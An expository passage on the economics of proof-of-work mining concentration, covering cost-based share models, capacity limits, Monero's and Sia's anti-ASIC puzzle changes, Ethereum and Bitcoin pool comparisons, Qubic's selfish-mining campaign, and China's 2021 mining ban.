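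Let the prize be 1 and miner i's cost per unit be c_i. Each unit of hashing power earns the prize divided by the total number of units, an amount Arnosti and Weinberg write as c*. A miner that buys another unit earns c* on it but also dilutes the earnings of every unit already running. If the miner owns a share x_i of those units, it bears that share of the loss, so its net gain is only c* × (1 − x_i). It keeps buying until this gain has fallen to its cost, c_i. Rearranging gives its share:

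x_i = max(1 − c_i/c*, 0)

The formula takes a maximum because a miner whose cost is above c* buys nothing, which makes c* the break-even cost. It is the only value at which all the shares add up to 1, since raising c* raises the share of every active miner. With n active miners, c* equals the sum of their costs divided by n − 1.

If three miners have costs of 4, 5 and 6, then c* is 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, and their shares are 46.7%, 33.3% and 20%. A fourth miner with a cost of 8 would stay out, because it would lose money even on its first unit. The cheapest miner's costs are a third lower than the most expensive active miner's, but its share is more than twice as large. If the cheapest miner cut its costs by 10%, to 3.6, its share would rise to 50.7%, which is enough to rewrite the ledger.

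The effect is stronger when there are many small miners. A hundred miners with equal costs would each have 1% of the network. If one of them cut its costs by 10%, its share would rise to 10.8% and each of the others would fall to 0.9%. A miner with 1% of the network has costs only 1% below break-even, so a 10% saving is about ten times its margin.

Arnosti and Weinberg also give a quick test of whether a miner can take part. The test adds up the percentages by which each cheaper miner's costs fall below the miner's own. If the total is 100 or more, the miner stays out. For the miner with a cost of 8, the percentages are 50, 37.5 and 25, which add up to 112.5. In one of the paper's examples, the miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so they are all less than twice the lowest. Even so, only seven miners take part, however many there are, and the two cheapest have over two-thirds of the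 hashing power.

The size of the prize doesn't affect who mines, as Dimitri had already found. If it doubles, every active miner doubles its hashing power and everyone else stays out. Dimitri also showed that at least two miners always remain, because with two miners c* is the sum of their costs, which is higher than either. Dimitri concluded that mining seems to resist monopoly. But in one of Dimitri's examples, three miners have costs of 3, 4 and 5, and the first cuts its cost to 0.5. The third miner leaves and the first ends up with 89% of the hashing power, so the second miner's 11% would do little to protect the ledger.

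### Economies of scale

The analysis so far has assumed that each unit costs a miner the same however many it buys. Arnosti and Weinberg represent the savings of large sites by making rewards proportional to investment raised to a power α, slightly above 1. At α = 1.05 the advantage is modest. A miner that doubles its effective hashing power spends 93.5% as much on the second half as it did on the first.

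Even this is enough to limit the number of miners. A miner with share x spends αx(1 − x) at its best size, and it will take part only if this is no more than its reward, x. Its share must therefore be at least 1 − 1/α, so there can be at most α/(α − 1) miners. At α = 1.05 the limit is 21 miners, each with at least 4.8%, and at α = 1.1 it is 11. These limits apply even if all miners have identical costs.

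Economies of scale can also protect established miners from more efficient rivals. Under Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, twenty established miners with equal costs can keep out a newcomer whose costs are nearly 5% lower if α is about 1.053. The newcomer would have to start large to benefit from the same economies, and too little of the prize would be left to make entry worthwhile.

Bitcoin's rules may also give large miners a small advantage. When two miners find a block at nearly the same time, only one block can stay in the ledger, and whoever finds the next block decides which. A large miner is more likely to find that next block, and will add it to its own earlier one. Other researchers have shown that large miners may also gain by delaying when they announce a block. Arnosti and Weinberg give a hypothetical example in which a miner with 10% of the hashrate earns 11% of the rewards. Many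 researchers consider such gains minor, but in Arnosti and Weinberg's model they encourage further concentration.

None of these results depends on mining chips. They would hold even if every miner used graphics cards and costs differed only because of electricity prices.

### When cheap power runs out

These models assume that the miner with the lowest costs can buy as much hashing power as it likes at the same low cost. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah argue in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) that this assumption exaggerates concentration. Large miners buy electricity under wholesale contracts that limit how much they can buy, so they have to pay more to expand past that limit.

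Capponi and colleagues therefore add a cost that grows with size. For a miner with hashrate h_i, one more unit costs c_i + γh_i, where a larger γ represents scarcer capacity. The miner stops expanding when this cost reaches its net gain, c* × (1 − x_i). A newcomer still compares only c_i with c*, because its first unit uses hardly any capacity. But large miners now expand less, so total hashing power falls and each unit earns more. This raises the break-even cost, so miners with higher costs can enter.

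In the earlier example, the miner with a cost of 4 would choose to buy 0.062 units of hashing power. If its power contract limits it to 0.03, the other miners expand, but not enough to replace all the missing hashing power, and the break-even cost rises from 7.5 to about 8.4. The miner with a cost of 8 now enters with about 5% of the hashing power. The capped miner has about 25% and the other two have about 41% and 29%, so the lowest-cost miner is no longer the largest.

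This only illustrates the mechanism, since the limit used by Capponi and colleagues is gradual and applies to every miner. The table adds one version with such a limit and another in which the miners have bought better machines.

| Case | Cost 4 | Cost 5 | Cost 6 | Cost 8 | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 46.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Cheapest miner capped at 0.03 units | 25.3% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 5.1% | 8.4 |
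| Gradual limit on every miner (γ = 50) | 36.9% | 30.1% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 9.4 |
| No limit, but better machines halve each miner's cost gap with the cheapest | 38.5% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 6.5 |

When miners have limited capacity, a larger prize leads them all to expand, but the largest have the least spare capacity, so smaller miners gain share and new ones enter. A smaller prize has the opposite effect. Capponi and colleagues cite reports from China that many small farms shut down or switched to other coins after the May 2020 halving.

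### Do better chips help small miners?

Capponi and colleagues also conclude that new mining chips tend to make mining less concentrated. In their model, miners can replace some or all of their machines with the latest ones before they compete. Upgrading does little for a miner whose costs are already low and much more for one with old, inefficient machines, because every active miner ends up closing the same fraction of the gap between its own costs and those of the newest hardware.

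In the last row of the table, that fraction is a half and the newest machines bring costs down to 4. The costs of 5, 6 and 8 fall to 4.5, 5 and 6, so the fourth miner can enter even without a capacity limit. Its profit would be only about 0.6% of the prize, so it would enter only if setting up cost less than that.

This result depends on the model's questionable assumption that a miner that replaces all its machines reaches the same basic cost as everyone else, whatever it paid before. A new machine does not lower the price of electricity. Suppose two miners use the same chips, but one pays twice as much for power. A new generation of chips that uses half as much electricity per guess halves the electricity cost per guess for both, so one still pays twice as much as the other. If the miner with cheaper power has a limited supply, it can now run twice the hashrate on it, so the limit does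 not become tighter. If electricity is their only cost, both miners' shares stay the same.

Better chips therefore help small miners catch up only if they started with older machines and can get the new ones. In the version of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* published in 2023, investment spreads mining out unless larger miners have a significant advantage in acquiring new hardware, as they often have had.

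### The calibration and the test

To estimate how large these effects might be, Capponi and colleagues set the model's parameters to match Bitcoin between January 2020 and April 2021. Miners then earned about $20 million a day with a combined 120 EH/s, or 16.7 cents per TH/s. The model is set up with twenty miners. The miner with the lowest costs uses Bitmain's S19 Pro and pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, so its cost is 3.55 cents per TH/s a day. The other miners' costs rise in equal steps up to the break-even point of 16.7 cents.

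In the calibrated model, both new hardware and a larger reward made miners' shares of the hashrate more equal. New hardware had little effect on the cost of acquiring a given share, because the lower cost per guess largely offset the growth of the network. A larger reward made an attack much more expensive.

However, the calibration cannot show how concentrated mining was. In the model, a miner's share is proportional to the gap between its cost and the break-even cost, so twenty evenly spaced costs always produce evenly spaced shares. These run from 10% for the largest miner to zero for the last, and the six largest miners together hold a majority. Capponi and colleagues found similar effects with 10 and 50 miners, but the even spacing is still an assumption.

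With the same costs but no capacity limit, only four of the twenty miners would remain, and the largest would have 42%. The cost of 3.55 cents covers only electricity. A machine bought at $30 per TH/s and used for three years would add about 2.7 cents a day. If the costs were spaced again from that higher starting point, still only six miners would remain.

Capponi and colleagues then tested one of their model's predictions. Without capacity limits, hashrate should rise in proportion to the reward. With the limit in their model, it should rise only with the square root of the reward (an exponent of 0.5), so doubling the reward would raise hashrate by 41%. They compared three-month changes in hashrate with changes in the reward over the previous three months, using data from January 2017 to April 2021. They estimated an exponent of 0.29, which means that doubling the reward raises hashrate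 by about 22%. When they used bitcoin's price in place of the reward, the estimate was 0.34. Capponi and colleagues suggest that costs may rise even more steeply with size than they had assumed.

The result is strong evidence that hashrate responds slowly to the reward, but weaker evidence of a shortage of cheap power. New machines can take more than three months to arrive, so some of the response would come too late to be measured. Miners also have little reason to switch off machines they have already paid for. The abstract of *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work–Based Cryptocurrencies* (2023) reports that the hashrate of coins mined on specialised hardware, such as Bitcoin, reacts less to a fall in price than that of other coins. This could produce a low exponent even without a limit on power. The data also contain less information than 102 independent observations would, because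 the three-month periods overlap and only about 17 separate ones fit into the four years.

### Why one producer may supply everyone

Neither of these models explains who makes the machines. In the 2022 version of their paper, Arnosti and Weinberg let every miner also manufacture hardware. A miner's cost is now the cost of making or buying a machine plus the cost of running it. Miners first set prices for their machines, then decide how many to buy and from whom.

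Every buyer wants the lowest cost per guess, so the seller offering it gets all the orders. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the most efficient producer supplies the whole market. That producer charges no more than the second most efficient producer would spend to make an equivalent machine, because the rival could undercut any higher price.

The most efficient producer usually earns more by selling its machines than by keeping them all for itself. The three miners with costs of 4, 5 and 6 show why. Suppose the first can make a unit of hardware for 1, while the other two make their own for 2. If the first refuses to sell, its rivals use their own hardware and it gets 46.7% of the prize. If it sells hardware at a price of 2, its rivals' costs and everyone's shares stay the same, but it also earns a profit of 1 on each of the 0.071 units the others buy.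 This raises its total profit by about a third.

A hardware producer can earn more by refusing to sell if its sales would bring in new miners who could not make good hardware themselves. Arnosti and Weinberg give an example in which the producer earns 0.444 of the prize by keeping its hardware and 0.438 by selling. They consider such cases unlikely because they require every miner with low running costs to also be good at making hardware.

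The later version also explains why concentrated mining is profitable. Each miner's profit, as a fraction of the prize, is the square of its share, so total profit is proportional to the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of squared shares. In the three-miner example, the index is about 3,690 out of 10,000, and the miners keep 36.9% of the prize as profit. A hundred equal miners would keep only 1%.

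For October 2020, Arnosti and Weinberg calculated a break-even cost of 93 cents per million trillion guesses, or about 8 cents per TH/s a day. Under their model, a miner with a cost of 88 cents would have 5.4% of the hashrate, and one with a cost of 83 cents would have 10.8%. The second miner would make four times as much profit as the first, with costs less than 6% lower.

### Which model fits which layer

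The one-producer result fits Bitmain's dominance of the market for mining machines fairly well. Bitmain's share was lower in early 2020, when rivals had machines of similar quality, as one would expect if buyers choose the machine with the lowest cost per guess. Bitmain also mined while selling machines to competing miners. Arnosti and Weinberg infer from its prospectus that it earned 6.2% of the world's mining revenue in 2017.

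Rivals have survived partly because Bitmain depends on foundry capacity, whereas the best producer in the model can make unlimited numbers of machines. The model also leaves out one-time design costs, which would favour a single producer even more. Capponi and colleagues assume that a separate monopolist supplies the machines, so their model cannot explain concentration among machine producers.

The result does not require specialised chips either. Most miners preferred AMD's graphics cards to Nvidia's in 2011 for the same reason, a lower cost per guess.

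For ownership, the model without capacity limits best fits the arrival of mining chips in 2013. The first Avalon used about 97% less electricity per guess than a leading graphics card, and its purchase price for a given hashrate was also about 97% lower. By Arnosti and Weinberg's test, two miners with costs 97% lower are enough to drive out everyone else. Miners did stop using graphics cards for Bitcoin, though not immediately.

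The model with capacity limits better explains the pattern of ownership after most miners could buy similar chips. The 49 firms in the University of Cambridge survey averaged about 1% of the hashrate each in 2024. In the model without limits, shares that small would mean their costs averaged only about 1% below the break-even point. If electricity were their only cost, that would be 0.05 cents on a price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real electricity prices vary far more than that, so something must have kept the miners with the lowest costs from expanding. Makarov and Schoar's finding that concentration rises when bitcoin's price falls also fits the model with limits, because the size of the prize doesn't affect miners' shares in the model without them.

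Slow deliveries of machines, a lack of finance or reluctance to bet more on bitcoin's price would also have held miners back, so the limit need not have been the supply of cheap power. Some of these limits ease over time, because a company that has used all the power at one site can build another. Capponi and colleagues expect this to help newcomers as much as established miners, since doubling the number of sites only doubles the expected reward. That would not hold if large companies could borrow more cheaply or get machines sooner.

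Neither model includes pools. Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa (2019) explain in *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance* how a machine maker could come to dominate them. A maker that also runs a pool has a reason to charge low fees, because miners who keep more of their income buy more machines. As its pool grows, the maker gains influence over Bitcoin's rules. When the community splits over a rule change, the version with more hashrate is likely to win, and pool operators decide which version their members' machines support. Members who disagree can leave in protest, but each would rather let others do it, as at GHash.io in 2014.

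Bitmain fits this description up to 2021. Ferreira and colleagues calculate that pools linked to the company had at least about 30% of the hashrate from October 2016 until early 2021. In August 2017, after a long dispute over block size, Bitmain helped sponsor Bitcoin Cash, a separate coin with larger blocks. Bitcoin continued without that change, so Bitmain's share of the pools was not enough to impose it. The model fits less well after 2021, because the pool that grew most was Foundry, which does not make mining machines.

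## 2014 to 2025: coins that tried to keep specialised chips out

In the economic models, mining can become concentrated whatever hardware miners use. Several other cryptocurrencies tried to keep specialised mining chips out, so they offer a rough test of this. The most useful comparison is with Ethereum, the second-largest coin, which people mined mostly with GPUs until mining ended in September 2022.

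Monero, a coin designed to hide who pays whom, made the most persistent effort to keep specialised chips out. *PoW change and key reuse* (dEBRYUNE and dnaleor, 2018) gave the project's reasons. It argued that if people can mine on ordinary computers, miners will be numerous and hard to pressure into blocking a payment. Governments would also struggle to license general-purpose chips, but could order the few makers of mining chips to add a remote off switch. Hobbyists who don't count their costs also slow the growth of large miners. The project conceded that mining chips "may be inevitable", but said any transition to them should give ordinary miners fair access.

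### Puzzles that need memory

Bitcoin's puzzle suits a fixed circuit partly because it needs almost no memory. A memory-hard puzzle makes miners store and reread a large amount of data for every guess. As *HashCore* (2019) explains, memory costs about the same for custom and ordinary hardware, so a custom chip has a smaller advantage on a puzzle that needs more of it. *Bandwidth-Hard Functions from Random Permutations* (2022) describes a similar approach, in which fetching data from memory uses most of the electricity and a custom chip can save only on the rest.

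If memory makes up half the cost of a guess, a chip that did everything else for free would only halve the cost. But miners compete for a fixed prize, and by Arnosti and Weinberg's test, two miners with half everyone else's costs are enough to drive the others out. A memory-hard puzzle therefore makes a mining chip less profitable to design, but the first firm to build one can still take much of the prize.

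Litecoin, launched in 2011, used the memory-hard function scrypt. Litecoin's version needed only 128 kilobytes per guess, which fits easily on a chip. Within about three years, manufacturers were selling scrypt mining chips. Other coins tried to raise the cost of designing chips by combining many hash functions, such as the eleven in X11. *Time-Variant Proof-of-Work Using Error-Correction Codes* (2020) reports that miners could buy specialised chips for X11 and two longer versions, X13 and X15. *Prospective Hybrid Consensus for Project PAI* (2019) concludes that chips tend to appear for supposedly resistant puzzles whenever there is enough money in it.

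Ethereum's more demanding puzzle, Ethash, used a dataset that started at about a gigabyte and kept growing. Each guess required reading 64 randomly chosen pieces of it, about 8 kilobytes in all, so a miner's speed depended mainly on how fast its memory could deliver data. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card can read about 760 gigabytes a second, enough for about 93 million guesses.

Bitmain still built a machine for Ethash, the Antminer E9. TechPowerUp's *Bitmain Releases Antminer E9 Ethereum ASIC* gives its speed as 3 billion guesses a second at 2,556 watts. Bitmain advertised that speed as equal to 32 of these cards, which would use four times as much electricity at their rated 320 watts each. Many miners ran their cards below that rating, so the E9's real advantage was probably smaller.

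### Changing the puzzle twice a year

Monero's original puzzle, CryptoNight, also relied on memory, but in March 2018 Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, a machine with a chip built to mine it. *Forking for ASIC Resistance* (Kurokawa, 2018) compared the X3 with an AMD graphics card. The X3 made 220,000 guesses a second on 550 watts, and the card made 1,100 on 110 watts. The X3 therefore made 40 times as many guesses per unit of energy, and about 95 times as many per dollar of purchase price.

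Monero's developers had already announced a second defence, which was to alter CryptoNight slightly at every scheduled software update, twice a year, and sooner in an emergency. Even a small change can make a fixed circuit useless, while owners of graphics cards would only have to update their software. Since even a streamlined chip project took at least six months, a chip maker that started work after one change would finish at about the time of the next and have no time to recover its design cost.

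The policy also gave chip makers a reason to mine in secret, because announcing a chip would provoke an emergency change, while a secret chip could be used until the next scheduled update. Bitmain had already mined another coin, Sia, from November 2017 before revealing its machine in January 2018.

Monero's first change took effect on 6 April 2018. CryptoGlobe (2018) reported that the hashrate fell from just over 1 billion guesses a second to a low of 157 million. Within days, a splinter project that kept the old puzzle had about 907 million, so most of the missing machines seemed to have kept mining the old version, though some had probably just not updated yet. Kurokawa found that by the end of May, Monero was still missing almost half its former hashrate, about 500 million guesses a second, and that roughly the same amount remained on the old ledger.

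Kurokawa warned that hashrate cannot be matched to a type of machine. Much of it might have come from botnets, networks of hijacked computers, whose controllers had failed to update them. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) found that only 27.6% of 2,235 malicious mining campaigns were active after the April change. But these campaigns differed greatly in size, and some had ended earlier for other reasons, so the figure is weak evidence of their share of the hashrate. Hidden mining chips better explain why some machines stayed on the old ledger for weeks. Anyone mining with a graphics card could have updated their software and earned the more valuable coin, but a chip built for the old puzzle could not switch.

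Mining chips had probably returned by early 2019, even though Monero changed its puzzle again in October 2018. Participants in a February community meeting discussed a disputed estimate that chips made up 85% of the hashrate (Monero Project, *Logs for the Community Meeting Held on 2019-02-16*, 2019). After Monero changed the puzzle again in March, CryptoGlobe (2019) reported that the hashrate fell 84%, from 1.3 billion to 210 million guesses a second. This drop is close to the 85% estimate, but it was measured in the first hours after the change, when miners who had not yet updated would also have been missing.

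In early 2019 Vorick expected that changing the mining puzzle every six months would keep specialised chips out for another year, or two at most. At least two general-purpose mining machines were in development that would outperform GPUs and adapt to each new puzzle.

Frequent changes caused other problems. After a change, an attacker needed far less equipment to gain a majority of the mining power until enough new miners arrived. Changes could also leave users on the wrong version of the ledger. Kurokawa counted about 1,000 downloads of unsigned software from the anonymous developers who had continued the old version.

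### Sia chooses whose chips will work

Sia's developers changed the coin's mining puzzle to disable machines from Bitmain and Innosilicon but not those from Obelisk. CoinDesk's *Kill Switch Engage* reports that they made the decision in 2018. Obelisk belonged to Nebulous, the company that developed Sia, and Vorick ran both.

Vorick argued that Innosilicon had become a monopoly. According to Vorick, it controlled 37.5% of Sia's hashrate through its own mining and charged other miners about twice what its machines cost to make, because nobody else sold a comparable machine. The change would disable most of the network's hashrate and tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Vorick thought the two rivals could have replacements ready in three or four months.

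In the 2019 talk, Vorick explained how a chip maker can prepare for such a change. The maker adds a hidden switch that makes the chip compute a slightly different function, and tells the developers about it only if someone misuses rival machines. The developers can then adopt that function, which disables every chip without the switch. Vorick called this a "political nightmare".

Sia users seemed to broadly support the change, but some accused the developers of protecting their own investment. Competitors had beaten Obelisk to market twice, and it had shipped its first machines weeks late. Whatever the motive, the decision temporarily gave one company control over both the rules and the supply of usable chips. Monero's developers sold no chips, but they could also decide which miners' equipment remained useful.

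### Random programs

In late 2019 Monero replaced CryptoNight with RandomX, an algorithm meant to make ordinary processors the best hardware for mining. Chip designers can build any fixed sequence of operations into a circuit, so RandomX uses a different sequence for every guess.

According to the RandomX design document, the algorithm uses a miner's guess to generate random bytes, which form a program because any eight bytes are a valid instruction. The program has 256 instructions and runs 2,048 times. It does several kinds of arithmetic, uses a small working memory that fits in a processor's cache (its fast built-in memory), and on each pass reads from a dataset of about 2 gigabytes. The algorithm uses the result to generate another program, and after eight programs it hashes the final output.

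Each chain has eight programs, and nobody can know the next program before finishing the current one. This prevents a designer from saving money by building a chip that runs only the easier programs. A chip that could handle half of all programs would complete only about one chain in 256.

*State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that ordinary processors already handle each feature RandomX uses well, but that each would take up extra space on a mining chip. *HashCore*, which proposes a similar kind of puzzle, treats an ordinary processor as a highly optimised ASIC that anyone can already buy. By this reasoning, a mining chip for RandomX would have to closely resemble an ordinary processor.

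Bitmain's first RandomX machine, the Antminer X5 of 2023, seems to confirm this. According to CriptoNoticias, it used chips based on RISC-V, an open design for general-purpose processors. Bitmain says its successor, the X9, makes a million guesses a second on 2,472 watts. Million Miner, a seller of mining machines, puts a leading server processor at about 30,000 guesses a second on 360 watts. By these figures, the X9 is about five times as efficient.

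| Puzzle | Specialised machine | Compared with | Guesses per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (Bitcoin) | Avalon, 2013 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 33–57 times as many |
| CryptoNight (Monero until 2019) | Antminer X3 | AMD Radeon HD 7990 | 40 times |
| Ethash (Ethereum) | Antminer E9 | Nvidia RTX 3080 | about 4 times |
| RandomX (Monero since 2019) | Antminer X9 | AMD EPYC 9654 | about 5 times |

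These ratios are rough because the machines come from different manufacturing generations. The Avalon's chips used much older technology than the Radeon's, so the table understates how well SHA-256 suits a fixed circuit. The X3, by contrast, is compared with a five-year-old card. Even so, Ethash and RandomX clearly reduced the advantage of specialised hardware.

A fivefold advantage is still large. Monero's hashrate was 7.17 GH/s on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero Hashrate Reaches 7.17 GH/s, 4.9% Below January Peak* (2026). About 7,200 X9s running at their advertised speed would have matched the whole network, using about 18 megawatts. X9 deliveries were due to begin in July, but the October hashrate was below its January peak, so X9s had not yet caused a visible surge.

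Monero's developers responded to Bitmain's machines with RandomX 2.0, released in March 2026. In CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, the cryptocurrency analyst Hugo Quinteiro says the new version reduces the machines' advantage but doesn't end it, and he expects Bitmain to improve its machines in response.

### Ethereum's pools compared with Bitcoin's

Ethereum's developers considered similar measures. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal would have changed Ethash to break existing mining chips, the first of which were due for delivery in mid-2018. Another, called ProgPoW, would have made the puzzle better suited to graphics cards. Ethereum adopted neither, so some miners used specialised machines, though most still used graphics cards.

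Three studies that compared Bitcoin and Ethereum over the same dates found that Ethereum's pools were more concentrated. If mining chips had caused the concentration of Bitcoin's pools, Ethereum's should have been less concentrated. The table's first row comes from *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018), its second from *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) and the others from *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020).

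| Dates | Measure | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 to May 2017 | Average share of the largest miners or pools | over 53% (top four) | 61% (top three) |
| 1–3 January 2019 | Fewest miners or pools with a majority | 4 | 2–3 |
| February 2019 to February 2020 | Share of the largest pool | 16.4% | 32.8% |
| February 2019 to February 2020 | Share of the five largest pools | 62.2% | 76.9% |

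Bitcoin's Herfindahl index, calculated from pool shares in the last period, was between about 820 and 1,080, depending on how the smaller pools divided the remaining share. Ethereum's was between 1,720 and 1,810, equivalent to fewer than six equal pools. Counting Bitmain's two pools as one raises Bitcoin's index to at most 1,470, still lower than Ethereum's.

*Characterizing relationships between primary miners in Ethereum by analyzing on-chain transactions* (2020) gives Ethereum an index of only 846. But that figure covers all blocks from July 2015 to November 2019, and combining years in which different pools led makes mining look more dispersed than it was at any one time.

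Pools can therefore become highly concentrated without specialised chips. Ethereum's miners also had less need to join pools for a steady income, since they found over 6,000 blocks a day, compared with 144 for Bitcoin. Governments could still disrupt pools whose miners used graphics cards. Spark Pool, which found nearly a third of Ethereum's blocks in 2019, suspended its service in September 2021 in response to Chinese regulation, as *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) reports.

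Chip design also remained concentrated. AMD and Nvidia supplied almost all graphics cards, so the Herfindahl index was at least about 5,000, compared with about 6,950 for Bitcoin machines in 2024. Access to the hardware differed more, because AMD and Nvidia had no reason to keep their best cards for their own mining.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about who owned the machines, because a pool's share doesn't show who its members were. Ethereum was also younger and smaller than Bitcoin, which may have affected its pools as much as the hardware did.

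Coins that still have no mining chips are also a poor control group, because a small coin may not be worth designing a chip for. Monero's miners receive 432 new coins a day, worth about $127,000 at mid-October 2025 prices. Bitcoin's miners earned about $20 million a day in early December 2026, even though income per guess hit a record low that month. If Monero's rewards had been that large, Bitmain and its rivals would have had far more reason to overcome RandomX.

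Concentration also varies widely among coins with mining chips. *Measuring Miner Decentralization in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2022) measured how evenly miners or pools shared the hashrate and expressed the result as a number of equal-sized miners. Litecoin and BSV, an offshoot of Bitcoin, had the equivalent of four or five, while Zcash had twelve to fourteen. All three had mining chips by then. In January 2019, however, two or three miners held a majority of Zcash's hashrate, so a coin's ranking can depend on the date and the measure.

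### Do mining chips protect a coin?

Some people in the industry argue that a coin is safer when it is mined with specialised chips, because the chips' owners lose money if the coin fails. Even a limited loss of confidence could hurt these owners. At December 2026 mining income, an S21 XP running on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would stop covering its power bill if bitcoin's price fell by 15%.

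Vorick called GPUs "insecure" because an attacker can rent them for a few hours and then give them back. GPU owners could often earn more by renting out their cards through the marketplace NiceHash than by mining, and NiceHash's customers could direct enough computing power at a small coin to overwhelm it. Bitcoin Gold, which had chosen a puzzle suited to GPUs, suffered a majority attack in May 2018.

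Kurokawa thought the abundance of graphics cards could also help defenders. AMD shipped 19.6 million of them in 2017, and 1.25 million cheap ones could have matched the mining power of all the Bitmain machines thought to be mining Monero, using $22,500 of electricity an hour. But the defenders would have had to find nearly 190 megawatts of power and persuade the cards' owners to help. An attacker could recruit the same cards and would choose when to attack.

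The protection that mining chips provide is also weak for a small coin that shares its puzzle with a larger one. Bitcoin Cash and BSV use SHA-256, as Bitcoin does, so someone with a small share of Bitcoin's hashrate could attack either and then return to mining bitcoin. It also does not deter attackers who would not mind the loss or would not bear it themselves, such as a hostile government, a pool operator or a chip maker with secret control over its customers' machines.

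In August 2025 Qubic, a cryptocurrency project that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, used them to mine Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim tested that claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025). They identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data and records collected by Monero users, then checked them against keys that Qubic published after each week of mining.

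From August to mid-October, Qubic found 23.38% of the Monero blocks observed. Its share exceeded half in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week. In several of its most active periods, Qubic had about 35% of the hashrate. Monero's miners find about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool of that size would find more than half of them in about 3% of hours by luck alone.

Qubic also tried selfish mining, in which a pool keeps a new block secret and starts work on the next. If the pool gets far enough ahead, it can release its blocks later and replace those other miners have found in the meantime. The tactic wastes rivals' work but also risks the pool's own blocks. Qubic's blocks spread slowly through the network, so other miners almost never built on them when two versions of the chain competed. In the standard model, selfish mining under those conditions pays only for a pool with more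 than a third of the hashrate. Qubic averaged 28.33% of the hashrate in the ten periods when it seemed to be using the tactic.

Qubic lost money by the tactic, as the model predicts. Lee and Kim estimate that it earned 11,045 blocks during those periods and the gaps after them, 4.0% fewer than it would have earned by mining honestly. This includes the benefit of the lower difficulty that followed each disruption. The campaign still harmed the network, which had to discard longer runs of blocks than usual. About 5% of the blocks Lee and Kim observed were left out of the ledger, including about 1,800 from other miners.

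Qubic may have wanted more than mining income, since it said it used the proceeds to buy back its own token and pay its miners bonuses. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price fell by 1.0%, while Qubic's token lost 43.2%. If Monero had collapsed, Qubic's miners could still have used their computers for something else.

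## 2021 to 2026: China's ban and the conversion of mining sites to AI

Monero's developers could shut out mining chips only by changing their own coin's puzzle. A government can act more directly by closing the buildings where the machines run. China did this in June 2021, when it had more Bitcoin mining than any other country. The ban is a rare test of whether a government can control a computing industry concentrated within its borders.

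The Block's *Here's the new geography of the bitcoin mining industry* (2021) reported that about 90 EH/s, roughly half the network, went offline after China's crackdown. So China's share just before the ban must have been around half, or somewhat more if some Chinese miners ignored the order. According to the University of Cambridge's *Bitcoin mining – an (un)surprising resurgence?* (2022), the network's hashrate fell as low as 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. It had almost fully recovered by 21 December, to 193.64 EH/s, and reached a new high of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022.

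The June low overstates how much hashrate the network lost. Analysts can't measure hashrate directly, so they infer it from the number of blocks that miners find. With half the machines gone, miners would have found about 72 blocks a day, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 12%. Bad luck therefore probably contributed to the lowest daily estimate of the summer. The university's country figures imply an average of about 120 EH/s in both June and August.

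Bitcoin's fixed prize helped the network recover. Once the difficulty had reset, each remaining machine earned about twice as many coins as before, because the miners who had stopped no longer took a share. This gave miners elsewhere a strong reason to expand, and owners in China a strong reason to ship their machines abroad instead of scrapping them.

### Where the machines went

BIT Mining, a listed Chinese company, had 50,113 machines in the regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai in May 2021. By late July it had 3,819 machines running in Kazakhstan and another 4,033 waiting there to be switched on. Bit Digital had kept 80% of its 40,000 machines in China. It sold about a third of its Chinese fleet, began shipping 14,500 machines to the United States, and planned to move the remaining 9,500 or so by the end of September.

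New machines also contributed to the recovery. The Block reported that Core Scientific, an American mining company, had 188,824 machines on order for itself and its customers, and that MARA, then called Marathon, had ordered more than 100,000. At about 100 TH/s each, these two orders would total 29 EH/s, nearly a third of what had gone offline in China, though some deliveries were not due until 2022. The machines came from Bitmain, so a Chinese company supplied much of the hardware that replaced China's lost hashrate.

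The table shows the University of Cambridge figures for the main countries. Those marked "about" follow from the published shares and totals.

| Country | August 2021 (EH/s) | Share | January 2022 (EH/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 35.4% | 71.0 | 37.84% |
| China | 0 | 0% | about 40 | 21.11% |
| Kazakhstan | about 22 | 18.1% | 24.8 | 13.22% |
| Canada | 11.5 | 9.6% | 12.2 | 6.48% |
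| Russia | 13.6 | 11.2% | 8.7 | 4.66% |

Kazakhstan had cheap power and a border with China, but its grid could not meet demand. The country's hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021, before repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop. The government also raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered sites. American mining was already growing before the ban, from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 EH/s in June. Miners clustered in a few states with cheap electricity and favourable laws. At the end of 2021, Georgia had 31% of the American total, and Texas and Kentucky had 11% each.

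### How researchers locate miners

A mining machine normally communicates only with its pool, so its location is hidden from the rest of the network. The pool's operator can see the internet address each machine connects from, which usually indicates its country. The University of Cambridge collected country totals from four pools, BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry, and used them to estimate each country's share of the whole network.

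This method fails when miners hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network or another intermediary, because the pool then sees the intermediary's address. Germany and Ireland appeared to have 3.06% and 1.97% of the world's hashrate, although the university knew of no significant mining in either country.

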